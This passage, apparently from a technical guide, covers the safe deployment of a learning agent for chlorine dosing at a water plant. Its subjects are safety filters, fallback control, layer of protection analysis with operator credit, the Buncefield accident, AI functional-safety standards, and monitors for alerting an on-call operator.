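Here $U$ is the set of actions that the range and rate limits permit, $f$ is the model's prediction of the next state, $S_{\text{safe}}$ is the safe set, and $W$ contains every disturbance the designer allows for. If the agent's proposed action $a_t$ meets the condition, it passes through unchanged.

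Suppose the filter in the example plant has to keep at least 0.9 mg/L of chlorine at the outlet, just above the interlock's 0.85. The water being dosed now could consume 0.8 to 1.2 mg/L before it leaves the tank, so the dose must be at least 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1 mg/L to cover the worst case. If the current dose is 2.0 and the agent proposes 1.9 to save chlorine, the filter applies 2.1.

The safe set is usually smaller than the set of states within the limits. Ledesma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Control for Water Distribution Networks*, points out that a system can be within its limits even when every possible action leads outside them. Suppose the town's reservoir must hold at least 500 m³ for firefighting. The morning peak draws 400 m³/h for three hours, and the plant can produce at most 300 m³/h. A reservoir with 600 m³ at 6 a.m. is within its limit, but it will be down to 300 m³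 or less by 9 a.m. The safe set at 6 a.m. therefore includes only volumes of 800 m³ or more.

The designer needs a set of states where some available action will always keep the plant inside the set, even under the worst allowed disturbance. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (2023) calls this a robust invariant set. With such a set, checking one step ahead is enough, because if the next state is in the set, a suitable action will exist there too, and so on indefinitely.

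Computing the set in advance is hard for a large plant. *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (2022) describes the alternative, a predictive filter that uses model predictive control to look several steps ahead. The simulation typically has to end with the plant in a small region that engineers already know to be safe.

The disturbance bound is a compromise. If the real water consumes more than the bound allows, the guarantee no longer holds. But if the designer assumes a demand of 2.0 mg/L at all times to be safe, the dose can never go below 2.9 mg/L, which leaves the agent almost nothing to decide.

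*Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) notes that a safety filter can certify any input, including a human's. It could therefore catch an operator who types 20 instead of 2.0, but the operator would need a deliberate way to override the filter in an emergency.

If an agent that is still learning proposes a dose of 4.0, the filter reduces it to 2.2, and the agent credits the result to 4.0, it learns something false about the plant. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) treats the filter as part of the environment, so the agent learns what happens when it proposes 4.0 with the filter in place. What it learned may be wrong once an operator changes a limit, so the log should contain both the proposed and the applied dose.

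### When no action qualifies

Suppose the water's chlorine demand rises to 2.8 mg/L. The filter would need a dose of 3.7 mg/L, but the range limit is 3.0 mg/L, which would leave a residual of only 0.2 mg/L. This is exactly the limit in US federal rules, which don't allow the residual entering the network to stay below 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours (eCFR, *§ 141.72 Disinfection*). But the water would fail the example plant's permit, which requires 100 mg·min/L, because it would reach only 0.2 × 120 = 24 mg·min/L.

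Someone must cut the flow, change the source or shut the plant down. Cutting the flow gives the chlorine longer to work, but to reach 100 at a residual of 0.2 the water needs 500 minutes in the tank. The flow would have to fall from 300 m³/h to 72, and lower still because the water goes on consuming chlorine. Cutting the flow would also mean overriding the interlock. An operator could raise the range limit to 3.8 and restore the residual to 1.0, but a demand of 2.8 suggests that something has entered the river, and it would be wise to find out what before adding more chlorine.

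The filter's software still has to output something in the meantime. Researchers have tried several answers:

- *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) softens the limits, so that the filter accepts a violation and steers back towards the safe set.
- Ledesma ranks the limits. The filter gives up the one on water age first, to protect the tank level.
- Rosenthal repeats the last target that passed the check.
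- Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, use a fixed order: stop safely, back up to the last state with a permitted action, plan again, and call a human.

Repeating the last accepted chlorine dose is a poor fallback because that dose suited water that has already flowed past. The robots' sequence of fallback steps can't be copied directly either, because it starts with a stop that engineers have verified for every state in the operating envelope, and a water plant may have no such stop. Calling the operator should also come first, since they need 45 minutes to arrive.

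### Which guarantees depend on the model

| Device | What it ensures | What has to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Range limit | The dose stays between two values | Flow reading, chemical strength, pump |
| Rate limit | The dose changes slowly | The same, and the clock |
| Watchdog | A silent agent loses control | Independent timer, working fallback |
| Filter with worst-case bound | The plant stays in the safe set at every step | Model, safe set, disturbance bound, sensor readings |
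| Filter with statistical margin | The plant probably stays within its limits | The same, and the estimate of the model's error |

The filter depends on sensor readings, which is easy to miss. In the case of the analyser that read high, the water appeared to consume 0.5 mg/L but really consumed 0.8. A filter that estimated demand from that analyser, with an allowance of 0.1 for error, would have required a dose of 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.5 mg/L. The agent had already chosen that dose, so the filter would not have prevented the harm. The fixed lower limit of 1.7 mg/L, though much simpler, would have prevented it.

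The best evidence on inaccurate models of water systems comes from Ledesma's laboratory network, which has pumps, two pressure zones and an elevated tank. In earlier tests without a filter, the agent repeatedly crossed the limits while it was learning. A filter whose model matched the equipment often overrode the agent for about five hours before the agent largely took over. In the next experiment, the filter's model had a tank 0.4 times the real size and half the real average demand. A second, statistical model learned the resulting error from live data and had nearly settled after three hours. From about the sixth hour, the tank level stayed within its limits, and the filter intervened only to keep the water in the tank fresh.

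This is encouraging, but the filter dropped its safety margin when the model was least certain, which is when a real plant should switch to the fallback. The margin grew with the uncertainty of the prediction, and if it exceeded half the distance between the limits, the software set it to zero so that the problem would still have a solution.

Other tests also show how much screening depends on the model. *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) used learned simulators to screen control actions at wastewater plants. In one set of tests, screening would have approved 187 actions that were unsafe because of nitrous oxide. An added check, which simulated the same action in different time segments and looked for disagreement, prevented 93 of those approvals but missed the other 94.

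Rosenthal's filter simulates 30 minutes ahead and tests nine limits, but it holds the feed disturbance at its present value, so it checks only one possible future rather than the full range of allowed disturbances. Most of its interventions were also unhelpful. In the main test, 534 of 590 arose because the operating target lay on a safety limit, so even good operation counted as a violation. The people who set the targets need to coordinate with those who set the limits.

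Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) warn in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that a filter that waits until the last moment can make the plant oscillate at the edge of the safe set. Their shield looks several steps ahead and intervenes earlier. It provides a hard guarantee only if the model covers everything the real system can do and someone supplies a safe fallback controller. They have tested it only in grid worlds (simple simulated mazes).

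Some researchers want to avoid hand-built models. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, trained the filter by reinforcement learning and gave it a formal safety certificate, but have so far tested it only numerically. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, adjust each action to lower a cost estimated by a neural network. This kept a simulated polymerisation reactor stable during start-up and two kinds of product change. The method has no formal proof, and the estimate may be poor in conditions that the logged data do not cover. For a plant today, a learned correction is better seen as an improvement to the agent than as a limit on it.

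### Switching to conventional control

The control system should switch to the fallback when the watchdog timer expires, when the plant leaves the operating envelope or when the operator presses the button. It should also switch if the filter has overridden the agent continuously for, say, an hour, because by then the filter is running the plant, and conventional control usually does that better.

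A careless switch from the agent to the fallback causes an abrupt change in the dose. Suppose the agent is dosing 2.2 mg/L, the water consumes 1.3 mg/L, and the analyser reads a residual of 0.9 mg/L against a target of 1.0 mg/L. The fallback is a PID loop with $K_p = 0.5$, so its proportional term is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Its integral term is still 1.6, a value left over from last month. The dose therefore drops from 2.2 to 1.65 mg/L at the switch, and two hours later water with a residual of 0.35 mg/L reaches the outlet and trips the interlock.

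To avoid this, the idle loop tracks the dose that the agent is applying. At every step the control system resets the loop's integral term $I$ to

$$I_t = u_t - K_p\,e_t - K_d\,\frac{de_t}{dt}$$

With a steady error, this gives 2.2 − 0.05 = 2.15, so the loop starts at exactly 2.2 and corrects from there. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. If the agent's last dose was the problem, the fallback would start from a bad value, so the control system should instead move to a preset dose at a safe rate. Returning control to the agent needs the same care, and an operator should approve it so that the plant does not switch back and forth between the agent and the fallback.

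Jang and colleagues use a decision rule that sends doubtful cases to conventional control. They treat this as only a loss of performance, which is reasonable only if the fallback is also safe in those conditions. They include the fallback in the written deployment contract, and in their tests they used model predictive control with limits tightened by 15%.

Plants tend to need the fallback in unusual conditions, but engineers tend to tune it for normal ones. On Rosenthal's simulated column, model predictive control had a total error of 0.122 in normal conditions, against 0.836 for PID. However, none of its fixed tunings was best both in normal conditions and far from them, and the one that was best in normal conditions failed badly elsewhere. Handing control to the fallback can still be right in a disturbance. When the feed changed, the language-model supervisor's error was about ten times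 that of model predictive control.

A fallback also gets worse without anyone noticing. If the agent runs the plant for two years, staff may replace a pump, change the coagulant or move a sensor without retuning the unused fallback loop. The idle loop can continuously calculate a dose to compare with the agent's, which reveals gross errors but does not test whether the loop can hold the chlorine level. To test that, the plant has to run on the fallback regularly, in different seasons, with an operator present. The test should include the physical switchover, because a routine change of pumps stopped the chlorine at Forehill.

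### Shutting down

Shutdown is the last resort because it depends least on the rest of the system. Closing a valve keeps unsafe water in the plant. But the town continues to use water, and once the reservoir is empty, pressure in the pipes falls and polluted groundwater can enter through leaks. The utility may then have to flush the network and tell people to boil water even after the plant restarts.

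US law does not always allow a shut-off as the fallback. Under the rules in eCFR, a surface-water system without filtration must have either backup disinfection equipment with its own automatic power supply, or a control that automatically shuts off the water when the residual disinfectant falls below 0.2 mg/L. If the state finds that a shut-off would create an unreasonable risk to health or interfere with fire protection, the utility must install the backup equipment. The clause does not cover a filtered plant like the one in the example, but the same reasoning applies.

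How long a shutdown stays safe depends on how much water is in the reservoir and how fast the town uses it. If the reservoir holds 2,300 m³, of which 500 m³ is reserved for firefighting, the town has 1,800 m³ to use. That lasts 12 hours at a night-time draw of 150 m³/h, which leaves the on-call operator plenty of time, but only four and a half hours at the morning peak of 400 m³/h. If the reservoir holds only 600 m³ when the morning peak begins, the usable 100 m³ lasts 15 minutes, and the operator is still half an hour away when the town starts to use the firefighting reserve. The example plant therefore needs a standby chlorine pump, with its own power supply and chlorine tank, that starts before the interlock has to close the valve. It also needs a reservoir level alarm that calls the operator while shutting down is still safe.

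## Deciding how much protection the operator can be counted on to give

A low-reservoir alarm protects the town only if the operator notices it, understands it and responds correctly in time. The designer needs an estimate of how often the operator will fail to do this. Chemical and oil companies use such estimates in layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which aims to be accurate only to within about a factor of ten.

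The analysis starts with an initiating event, such as a dosing error, and its frequency $f_0$ per year. For each safeguard, the team estimates a probability of failure on demand, the chance that the safeguard does not work when it is needed. Multiplying these gives the frequency of harm:

$$f = f_0 \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

The team repeats this for every cause, adds the results, and compares the total with a target that depends on how bad the harm would be.

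Suppose the agent in the example plant makes 0.5 dangerous dosing errors a year. The operator's response to an alarm has a 0.1 probability of failing, and an independent interlock that closes the outlet valve has a 0.01 probability of failing. Under-disinfected water then reaches the town 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005 times a year. If the target is 0.001, the plant's rate is half the target. Without the operator, the rate would be 0.005, five times the target, so meeting the target depends on the failure probability assumed for the operator.

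It also depends on the safeguards failing independently. The exact probability that safeguards $A$ and $B$ both fail is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

and LOPA replaces $P(B \mid A)$ with plain $P(B)$. That is wrong if one fault can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose the same technician calibrates the instruments for the cut-out and the alarm, and 30% of the cut-out's failures come from a mistake that also silences the alarm. When the cut-out has failed, the operator's response now fails 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 of the time. The result is about 0.0019 a year, almost twice the target, though neither safeguard has become less reliable on its own.

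### What earns the operator credit

For chemical plants and similar sites, Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, gives 0.1 as the typical chance that an operator fails to take the correct action in a well-designed system. The lowest figure it accepts is 0.01, and only where the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps reviewing them. An operator woken by a phone at 3 a.m. could easily fail more often than one time in ten.

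The operator is also only one part of the response. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the sensor, the alarm unit, the operator and the equipment they operate as a single function. Suppose the probability of failure is 0.02 for the sensor, 0.01 for the alarm unit, 0.1 for the operator and 0.02 for the valve. The response works only if all four do, so its probability of failure is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.98 ≈ 0.14. For the whole response to achieve 0.1, the operator's probability of failure must be no more than about 0.05.

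The requirements become much stricter if a company claims a failure probability below 0.1. HSE then treats the alarm and the operator together as a safety system that has to meet IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries. The standard allows an operator to form part of such a system. At 0.1 or above, the alarm still needs more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than an ordinary one.

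For alarms in the stricter group, HSE points to EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems. A designer would do well to apply its conditions at 0.1 too:

- The alarm is independent of the control system.
- It has a written procedure that is simple, obvious and always the same, and operators have trained in it.
- It looks different from other alarms, has the highest priority and stays on view for as long as it is active.
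- The company has stated how much work the operator can handle and has checked that claim.

The alarm must also come early enough for someone to assess the problem and act, including the 45-minute drive at night. If the example plant's operator could respond in time only by day, and half the errors happened at night, the total would be 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.00275 a year. Nights account for nine-tenths of this total, so improving the daytime arrangement further would hardly reduce it.

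Independence is the hardest condition to meet. In a talk on LOPA, HSE's laboratory (HSL, 2016) listed three common situations that invalidate the operator's credit: the alarm uses the control system's own sensor, the operator acts through equipment that belongs to another safeguard, or the operator has other demands on their time. The second is easy to overlook in the example plant. If the procedure for low chlorine is to close the outlet valve, a stuck valve defeats both the operator and the cut-out. The operator could instead stop the pumps that send water to the town.

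### When the alarm and the agent share an analyser

The first situation would arise with the chlorine analyser that read high if the alarm used the same analyser as the agent. The alarm would stay silent, and the operator would have nothing to respond to. The operator's failure probability for that event would then be 1, and the total would become 0.5 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year.

That figure assumes that every one of the agent's errors comes from the analyser. Usually only some do, so the analysis should treat them as a separate cause:

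| Cause of the dosing error | Times a year | Operator fails | Cut-out fails | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent errs, analyser correct | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| Analyser misleads agent and alarm | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.5 | | | 0.0014 |

The analyser causes only a fifth of the errors but more than two-thirds of the harm, and the plant misses its target. If the cut-out also uses the same analyser, the rate in the second row alone rises to 0.1 a year, or once a decade. Giving the alarm and the cut-out their own analysers, calibrated separately, would restore most of the protection.

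### Buncefield

On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot north of London, and the vapour exploded. No learning agent was involved, but the accident shows how five apparent safeguards can give only as much protection as two. This account comes from *Buncefield*, the COMAH Competent Authority's official report on the underlying causes.

The tank held 6 million litres. A gauge displayed the level in the control room and triggered three alarms at successively higher levels. A separate switch, set higher than all three, was supposed to sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

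Filling began at 6:50 p.m. on the 10th. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck, so the displayed level stopped rising while petrol kept flowing in. None of the three alarms could sound, because the reading stayed below the levels that triggered them. The supervisor was used to relying on the alarms and had no warning. The separate switch also failed, and at 5:37 a.m. petrol began to spill from the roof. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the cloud exploded, just after 6 a.m. Over 40 people were injured. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday and the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet.

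An analyst who gave each of the gauge's three alarms a failure probability of 0.1 and multiplied them would have put the chance of all three failing at 0.001. Once the gauge stuck, that chance was 1, because all three alarms depended on it. No alarm sounded, so it made no difference how well the supervisor would have responded to one.

The switch was independent of the gauge and failed for a different reason. It had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The installer's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, and left it off. Poor management of maintenance was behind both failures. The gauge had stuck repeatedly since a service in August, and neither the site's managers nor the contractors dealt with the problem effectively. LOPA would have missed this shared weakness even if the analyst had correctly counted two safeguards.

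After the accident, the investigation board recommended using a high-integrity system to prevent such overfills, according to HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. For a water plant, the more immediate lesson is to trace every alarm to its sensor before counting it as protection.

### Watching the agent does not count as a protection layer

At Buncefield, the screen showed a constant level for two and a half hours while the tank was filling. The discrepancy was visible, but nobody's task at the time was to compare the level with the flow. Similarly, an operator supervising an agent glances at trends between other jobs and is supposed to notice if something looks wrong.

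General supervision is worth having, but it is hard to quantify because it has no definite start, deadline or correct action. A response to an alarm has all three, so someone can test it and count the failures. The trade article *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* similarly distinguishes routine actions from interventions after a deviation. Only an intervention can count as a protection layer, and only if it is independent and prevents the event from escalating.

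The error rate may also already reflect the operators' supervision. If the figure of 0.5 errors a year comes from plant logs, it covers a period when operators were watching and probably corrected some bad doses before they became dangerous. Reducing the estimated risk by another factor of ten for "oversight" would then count that supervision twice. The operator should be credited only for responding to the alarm.

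The agent belongs in the first column of the calculation, as a possible cause. If it also prevents trouble, for example by raising the chlorine dose before a storm reaches the contact tank, that benefit will appear as a lower frequency of initiating events. The agent cannot act as a safeguard against its own errors, because whatever made it choose the wrong dose will usually stop it from correcting that dose.

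Whether to count the agent as a safeguard is less clear for events it did not cause. Analysts sometimes assign a conventional control loop a failure probability of 0.1 as a safeguard against someone else's error. But engineers know how a PID loop behaves when its inputs go out of range, whereas an agent is least predictable in rare conditions outside its training, which is when a safeguard has to work. It is sensible to give the agent no credit as a safeguard until someone has tested it in those conditions.

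There is also a limit to how low an error rate a plant can claim for the agent. HSE does not accept a dangerous failure rate below $10^{-5}$ an hour, or about 0.09 a year over 8,760 hours, for a control system not built as a safety system. With this rate and the cut-out alone, the example plant would reach 0.0009 a year, just inside its target without any help from the operator. Proving such a rate is difficult. If errors occur at random at a constant rate, then to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than a given yearly figure, a plant needs about three divided by that figure in error-free years. That is 34 years for 0.09, and six years even for 0.5. Proof is harder still for an agent that keeps learning, since its early record belongs to a different policy.

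### What the standards for AI allow

The main international document on the subject is ISO/IEC TR 5469. India has adopted its text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It sorts uses of AI by how closely they affect a safety function:

- Level A: the AI is part of the safety system.
- Level B: engineers use AI only while developing the safety system.
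- Level C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the safety system has to act.
- Level D: the AI is outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it.

A dosing agent whose errors trigger the cut-out is at level C. The document also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards fully cover Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for Class III. Deep learning models are more likely to be Class II or III. Under the document's example table, a Class II agent at level C is acceptable if it meets an appropriate set of requirements, but a Class III agent has no recognised route to acceptance.

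According to a footnote to that table, levels A to C apply only if learning takes place solely during development, and only level D allows learning in operation. A continually learning agent that makes 0.5 dangerous errors a year therefore fits none of the levels. The utility could freeze the policy between tested updates. Or it could try to show that fixed limits outside the agent's software keep its errors from ever reaching the safety system, but this would be hard to show if the cut-out has already had to act.

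The document also warns that a person overseeing the system sometimes does not reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. Its example is a driver who takes over from a cautious automated car without realising that there is black ice on the road. A water operator could make the same mistake by lowering a chlorine dose that the agent had raised for a good reason. The designs the document describes include close equivalents of the fallback and the safety filter.

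Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that none of this is binding, because a technical report contains no requirements, although courts may still take it as evidence of good practice. Ladkin also argues that the document's description of AI does not fit adaptive control. The document describes software that consults a model and produces something like a prediction, whereas an adaptive controller sends commands to the equipment and learns of their effects through the sensors. A dosing agent is a controller of this kind. The objection weakens the document's advice on analysing the agent's internals, but the levels still apply because they depend only on what the agent can affect.

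A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is supposed to turn the guidance into requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says it is needed because existing safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the scope of Part 1 includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, which is the arrangement in the example plant. The specification was not ready by mid-2026. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3, the worked examples, closed on 11 April, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. At the end of June, the consultancy Reynolds & Moore was still teaching from a draft and warned that the content might change. A utility writing a contract now can use the draft as a guide but should not promise compliance with it.

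### Is the operator's number good enough to multiply?

Critics doubt that anyone knows a human error probability well enough for this arithmetic. It depends on fatigue, workload, screen design and how many false alarms came before. HSE's guidance on alarm responses does not cover what reliability to assign to an operator, because the methods for estimating it need experts and are open to misuse. HSL considers LOPA poorly suited to complex systems. In *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, Logerot (2022) asks whether companies that claim the credit do enough to make sure that the response works 90% of the time.

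In the example, if the operator's true failure probability is 0.03, the plant's figure is 0.00015 a year, which is well inside the target. If the probability is 0.3, the figure is 0.0015 a year, which is outside it. An analyst at a desk could defend either probability.

Teams can assess the particular operator response instead of taking 0.1 from a table. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, by Stack and Delanoy at Dow Chemical, describes a method that breaks the response into steps and examines the time available and the conditions that affect performance. The method makes teams more consistent, but it still relies on judgement.

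A better reply is to measure whether operators can respond in time. The consultancy paper *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) recommends drills, simulations and tests on site. It adds that a person, unlike a cut-out, can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown. Most of its methods were in the draft of an industry guideline but not in the version published in 2015, so they are not settled practice.

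Drills can feasibly show that an operator's failure probability is below 0.1, but not that it is below 0.01. If every drill succeeds, a utility needs 29 drills to be 95% confident that the probability is below 0.1, since $0.9^{29} \approx 0.05$, and 299 to be as confident that it is below 0.01. The example plant needs only 14 successful drills, because its target allows a failure probability of up to 0.001 ÷ (0.5 × 0.01) = 0.2. Four operators doing one drill each per quarter would complete 14 drills within a year. Some drills have to be unannounced and at night, or the results will only show how operators perform when they are awake and expecting a test.

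The critics are right that the second digit of these numbers is meaningless. Uncertainty about the operator changes the result by a factor of about three in either direction, while a shared analyser changes it by a factor of ten. Tracing the wiring to find any shared analyser should therefore come first, and it doesn't require a theory of human error.

A utility that still distrusts the number can choose to give the operator no credit. To meet the target, the example plant would then need a cut-out that fails only 0.002 of the time, a second independent cut-out, or limits tight enough to reduce the agent's dangerous errors to 0.1 a year. Giving no credit is probably the better choice at a plant with one person on call at night. The operator would still answer the alarms, but the calculation would not include that extra protection.

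## Alerting the operator in time

An on-call operator can correct a problem only if the alert arrives in time, whether or not the risk calculation relies on the operator. The designer has to work out how early the alert must arrive, then find a monitor that can raise it by then without false alarms.

### The response-time budget

Take again the chlorine feed that fails at 2 a.m. in the example plant. Suppose the plant now has a second chlorine analyser just after the dosing point, so the fault shows within minutes instead of two hours later at the outlet. The first unchlorinated water needs 120 minutes to cross the contact tank, and the response uses up that time as follows:

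| Stage | Minutes used | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm detects the fault and confirms that it is not a blip | 10 | 110 |
| The operator drives to the plant | 45 | 65 |
| The operator finds the cause | 20 | 45 |
| The operator takes and tests a sample | 15 | 30 |
| The correction takes effect | 10 | 20 |

A margin of 20 minutes is small. If snow adds 15 minutes to the drive and the diagnosis takes 10 minutes longer, the operator is 5 minutes too late. During the day, when the operator doesn't have to drive, the margin is 65 minutes.

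The agent can use up the margin by keeping a reading near its target, because this delays the alarm. Suppose fertiliser washes into the river, and its ammonia turns the plant's chlorine into chloramines, which kill microbes much more slowly. Analysers for free chlorine often respond partly to chloramines too. As the reading starts to dip, the agent raises the dose by 0.2 mg/L every ten minutes, the most its rate limit allows, and this keeps the reading close to its target of 1.0 mg/L. With a fixed dose, the low-chlorine alarm would have sounded. Instead, the first alarm sounds when the dose reaches 2.8 mg/L, which takes 40 minutes from a starting dose of 2.0 mg/L. The margin becomes 20 − 40 = −20 minutes, and 100 m³ of poorly disinfected water leaves the tank.

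The plant therefore needs an alarm on how much the agent is compensating as well as on the result. The water's apparent chlorine demand (dose minus residual) starts at 1.0 mg/L and rises by 0.2 mg/L every ten minutes. An alarm set at 1.4 mg/L sounds after 20 minutes, which leaves the operator no margin. Lowering the threshold to 1.2 mg/L gives the operator a ten-minute margin, but ordinary changes in the river could also set off the alarm.

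The drive takes the most time, but the operator may be able to act before arriving. If they can stop the supply pumps from home, the suspect water stays in the tank while they travel. The town then depends on the reservoir for its water, so the operator has to know the reservoir's level before stopping the pumps.

### Ways to recognise that a person is needed

The simplest monitor checks whether each reading is within the operating envelope, for instance whether turbidity is below a fixed limit. It is easy to test and would catch spring meltwater muddier than any in the logs. But it checks each reading separately, so it misses unusual combinations of normal values.

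Novelty detection compares the whole set of readings with the training data. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

where $x$ is the current set of readings, $\mu$ their averages in the training data, and $\Sigma$ their covariance, which records how they vary together. Suppose turbidity and chlorine demand normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, $d$ is 1.5. If turbidity is 1.5 above and demand 1.5 below, $d$ is 6.7, although neither value is remarkable by itself.

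Unfamiliar conditions are often harmless, and a novelty detector cannot identify the ones that matter. Disagreement among several models trained separately on the same task may be a better reason to alert the operator. Their answers tend to differ more where training data were sparse.

Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, tested both approaches on a simulated electricity distribution network. Each model predicts a whole range of possible returns for the agent's chosen action, described by a quantile function $Q_b(\tau)$. With $B$ such predictions and their average $\bar Q$, the disagreement is

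$$D = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\int_0^1 \big(Q_b(\tau)-\bar Q(\tau)\big)^2\,d\tau$$

The average width of the models' individual ranges reflects randomness in the weather, prices and demand, which more training cannot remove. Wide ranges that are similar across all the models mean a risky day, while scattered ranges mean that the models lack relevant experience.

The two approaches were about equally good at spotting abnormal days. The chance that an abnormal day scored higher than a normal one was 0.97 to 0.99 for disagreement and 0.97 to 0.98 for four novelty detectors. Disagreement was better at ranking harm. Its rank correlation with lost reward was 0.61, while the correlation for the novelty detectors was slightly negative. The scores cover whole simulated days, so they do not show how early in the day an alert would have come.

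Zhang's system responds to high disagreement by handing control to a conventional optimiser. With the threshold set to miss 10% of the harmful cases used for calibration, the system handed over control on 76% of test days and removed 94% of the excess cost from broken limits. With the threshold set to miss 20%, it handed over on 62% of days and removed 88%. The tests deliberately included abnormal conditions, so handovers should be less frequent in an ordinary year. Still, taking over on three days out of four is feasible for a computer but not for an on-call operator, so disagreement is better suited to triggering the fallback than to triggering a phone call.

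Another option is to forecast each reading and compare it with the actual value. This can reveal that the plant is responding differently even when every reading is in its usual range, which neither the envelope check nor novelty detection does reliably. However, the comparison has to wait for the actual value. A forecast of chlorine at the tank outlet can be checked only after two hours, when the water is already leaving the tank.

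### Slow drift

Small errors that all point the same way can matter more than one large error. A drift statistic adds them up. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, from factory quality control is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - k)$$

where $e_t$ is the latest error and $k$ an allowance for ordinary variation. The monitor raises an alert when $S_t$ passes a threshold $h$.

When the analyser gradually read high, the apparent demand fell from 0.8 to 0.5 mg/L. Suppose it fell steadily over twelve hours, by 0.025 mg/L an hour, and that $e_t$ is the hourly shortfall from 0.8. With $k = 0.05$ and $h = 0.2$, the sum stays at zero for two hours, then grows to 0.025, 0.075, 0.15 and 0.25 over the next four. The alert therefore comes after six hours, when the true residual is 0.85 mg/L, just above the 0.83 that the permit requires. A plain alarm on a shortfall of 0.2 would have come after eight hours, when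 the residual had fallen to 0.80.

This works because the river's real demand stayed the same. If the river had become cleaner, the statistic would have climbed the same way, so the alert is only a reason for the operator to test the water. If software keeps updating the reference value of 0.8 from recent data, a slow enough fault will shift the reference too and never trigger an alert.

### Confident errors

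Disagreement has a blind spot that follows from simple algebra. If $B$ models predict $v_1,\dots,v_B$ with average $\bar v$, and the truth is $y$, their average squared error is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_b (v_b-y)^2 = (\bar v-y)^2 + \frac{1}{B}\sum_b (v_b-\bar v)^2$$

Disagreement between models measures the spread of their predictions but not the error they share. Suppose five models use the same false chlorine reading and predict 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 mg/L when the true level is 0.70 mg/L. The variance of their predictions is only 0.0002, while the squared error of their average prediction is 0.09, which is 450 times larger.

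Models that share training data and sensors often share errors like this one. Something similar may explain why the disagreement check by Simethy and colleagues caught only about half of the unsafe actions. Adding models does not help if they all depend on the same analyser, so the monitor also needs a second instrument or a hand sample.

A deliberate attack is even harder to detect. In Zhang's simulation, disagreement between the models generally rose when an attacker falsified the sensor readings, but that attacker was only trying to make the agent perform badly. An attacker who knew about the monitor could also try to keep the models in agreement.

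The monitor should run outside the agent's software, for the same reason as the limits and the watchdog. The agent can't report a fault that it can't detect, though it can usefully report that it has found no good action.

### A budget for the operator's attention

The most developed public attempt to make software alert its operator at the right moment is a power-grid competition with 100 participants, described in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021). Participants' software ran a simulated grid in five-minute steps through 24 test weeks, while an opponent disconnected a line about once a day. The software could raise an alarm when it had low confidence in its own actions, and each alarm had to specify one of three areas of the grid. Alarms counted for 30% of the total score and operating costs for 70%.

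Marot and colleagues modelled the operator's attention as a budget $\alpha_t$. Each alarm costs 1. Every five-minute step without an alarm restores a little, at a rate of 1.5 a day, up to a cap of 3:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \begin{cases}\alpha_t - 1 & \text{after an alarm}\\ \min(3,\ \alpha_t + 1.5/288) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An entry with too little budget cannot raise an alarm. Once it has used up its budget, it needs 16 hours (1 ÷ 1.5 days) to regain enough for one alarm and two days to regain the full budget.

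The best moment for an alarm is 35 minutes before the grid fails, which Marot and colleagues chose to give an operator time to study the problem. An alarm up to 25 minutes either side of that still earns something. For a warning $\ell$ minutes ahead, the score is

$$100\left(1-\frac{|35-\ell|}{25}\right)F$$

where $F$ is 1 if the alarm names the right area and 0.67 if it does not. A warning 45 minutes ahead therefore scores 60 in the right area and about 40 in the wrong one. A failure with no valid warning scores −200. A week without failure scores 100 however many alarms the entry raised, so the budget is the only thing that discourages false alarms.

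The scores listed for individual weeks fit a slightly different formula, in which the fraction is squared. With this formula, the same warning earns 84 or 56. It penalizes near misses less but does not change the window or the penalty for giving no warning.

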